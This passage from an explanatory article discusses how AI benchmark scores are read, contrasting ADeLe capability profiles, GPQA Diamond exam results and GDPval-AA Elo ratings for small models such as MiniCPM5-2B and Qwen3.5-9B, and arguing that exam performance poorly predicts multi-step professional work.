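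Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the study, reports in its article *ADeLe* "~88% accuracy" for predictions on new tasks, including for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1. That figure probably refers to AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions were right. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for the Llama model.

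The same method shows that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the abilities it tests. According to Microsoft, a model can score above 90% on one test labelled "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second requires more logic, abstraction and specialist knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning depended on several other abilities, so a gap on such a test could come from any of them.

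ADeLe could in principle put people and models on the same scales. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that all cognitive tasks may share a moderate number of basic capabilities, which humans, animals and machines have to different degrees. The published profiles cover only language models, so this idea still needs to be tested on people. The 15 profiled models predate Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B. If the pattern holds for these two models, both should have lower levels for knowledge than for reasoning.

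### Passing an exam and doing the work

A high knowledge score is just as unreliable a guide to general capability as a low one. MiniCPM5-2B scores 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, level with the experts OpenAI recruited, but it does much worse on professional work tasks.

Artificial Analysis tests models on tasks from real jobs in GDPval-AA and rates the results with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. The human baseline is 1,000, and MiniCPM5-2B reaches 831. On the usual Elo scale, its expected share of wins against the baseline is

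$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1000 - 831)/400}} \approx 0.27$$

That is a strong result for its size. Granite 4.2 8B has 647 points, which gives an expected share of about 12%, and Gemma 4 E4B has 178, which gives about 1%. But on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, MiniCPM5-2B fully completes only 1% of the tasks.

A small model can beat another on GPQA Diamond and still do worse on GDPval-AA. Qwen3.5-4B scores 77.1% on GPQA Diamond, seven points above both MiniCPM5-2B and OpenAI's experts. On GDPval-AA, which uses a different scale, it scores 11.7 and MiniCPM5-2B scores 19.6 in OpenBMB's comparison.

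Exam questions are easier than work in ways that have little to do with knowledge. Someone has already identified the problem, supplied the relevant details and made sure that an answer exists. Work also takes many steps, and errors compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Qwen3.5-9B scores 81.7% on GPQA Diamond but 18.0 on long planning tasks, as one would expect if such failures are common.

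Tests of professional work need the same scrutiny as the exams. An Elo score depends on who produced the human work and who judged it, and a model may lose because it formatted a document badly. Still, these tests measure something closer to what people mean when they ask whether a model can replace an expert. Qwen3.5-9B is probably well below human professionals at long, open-ended work, and similar models' results on such tasks are much better evidence for that than its failure to recall obscure facts.
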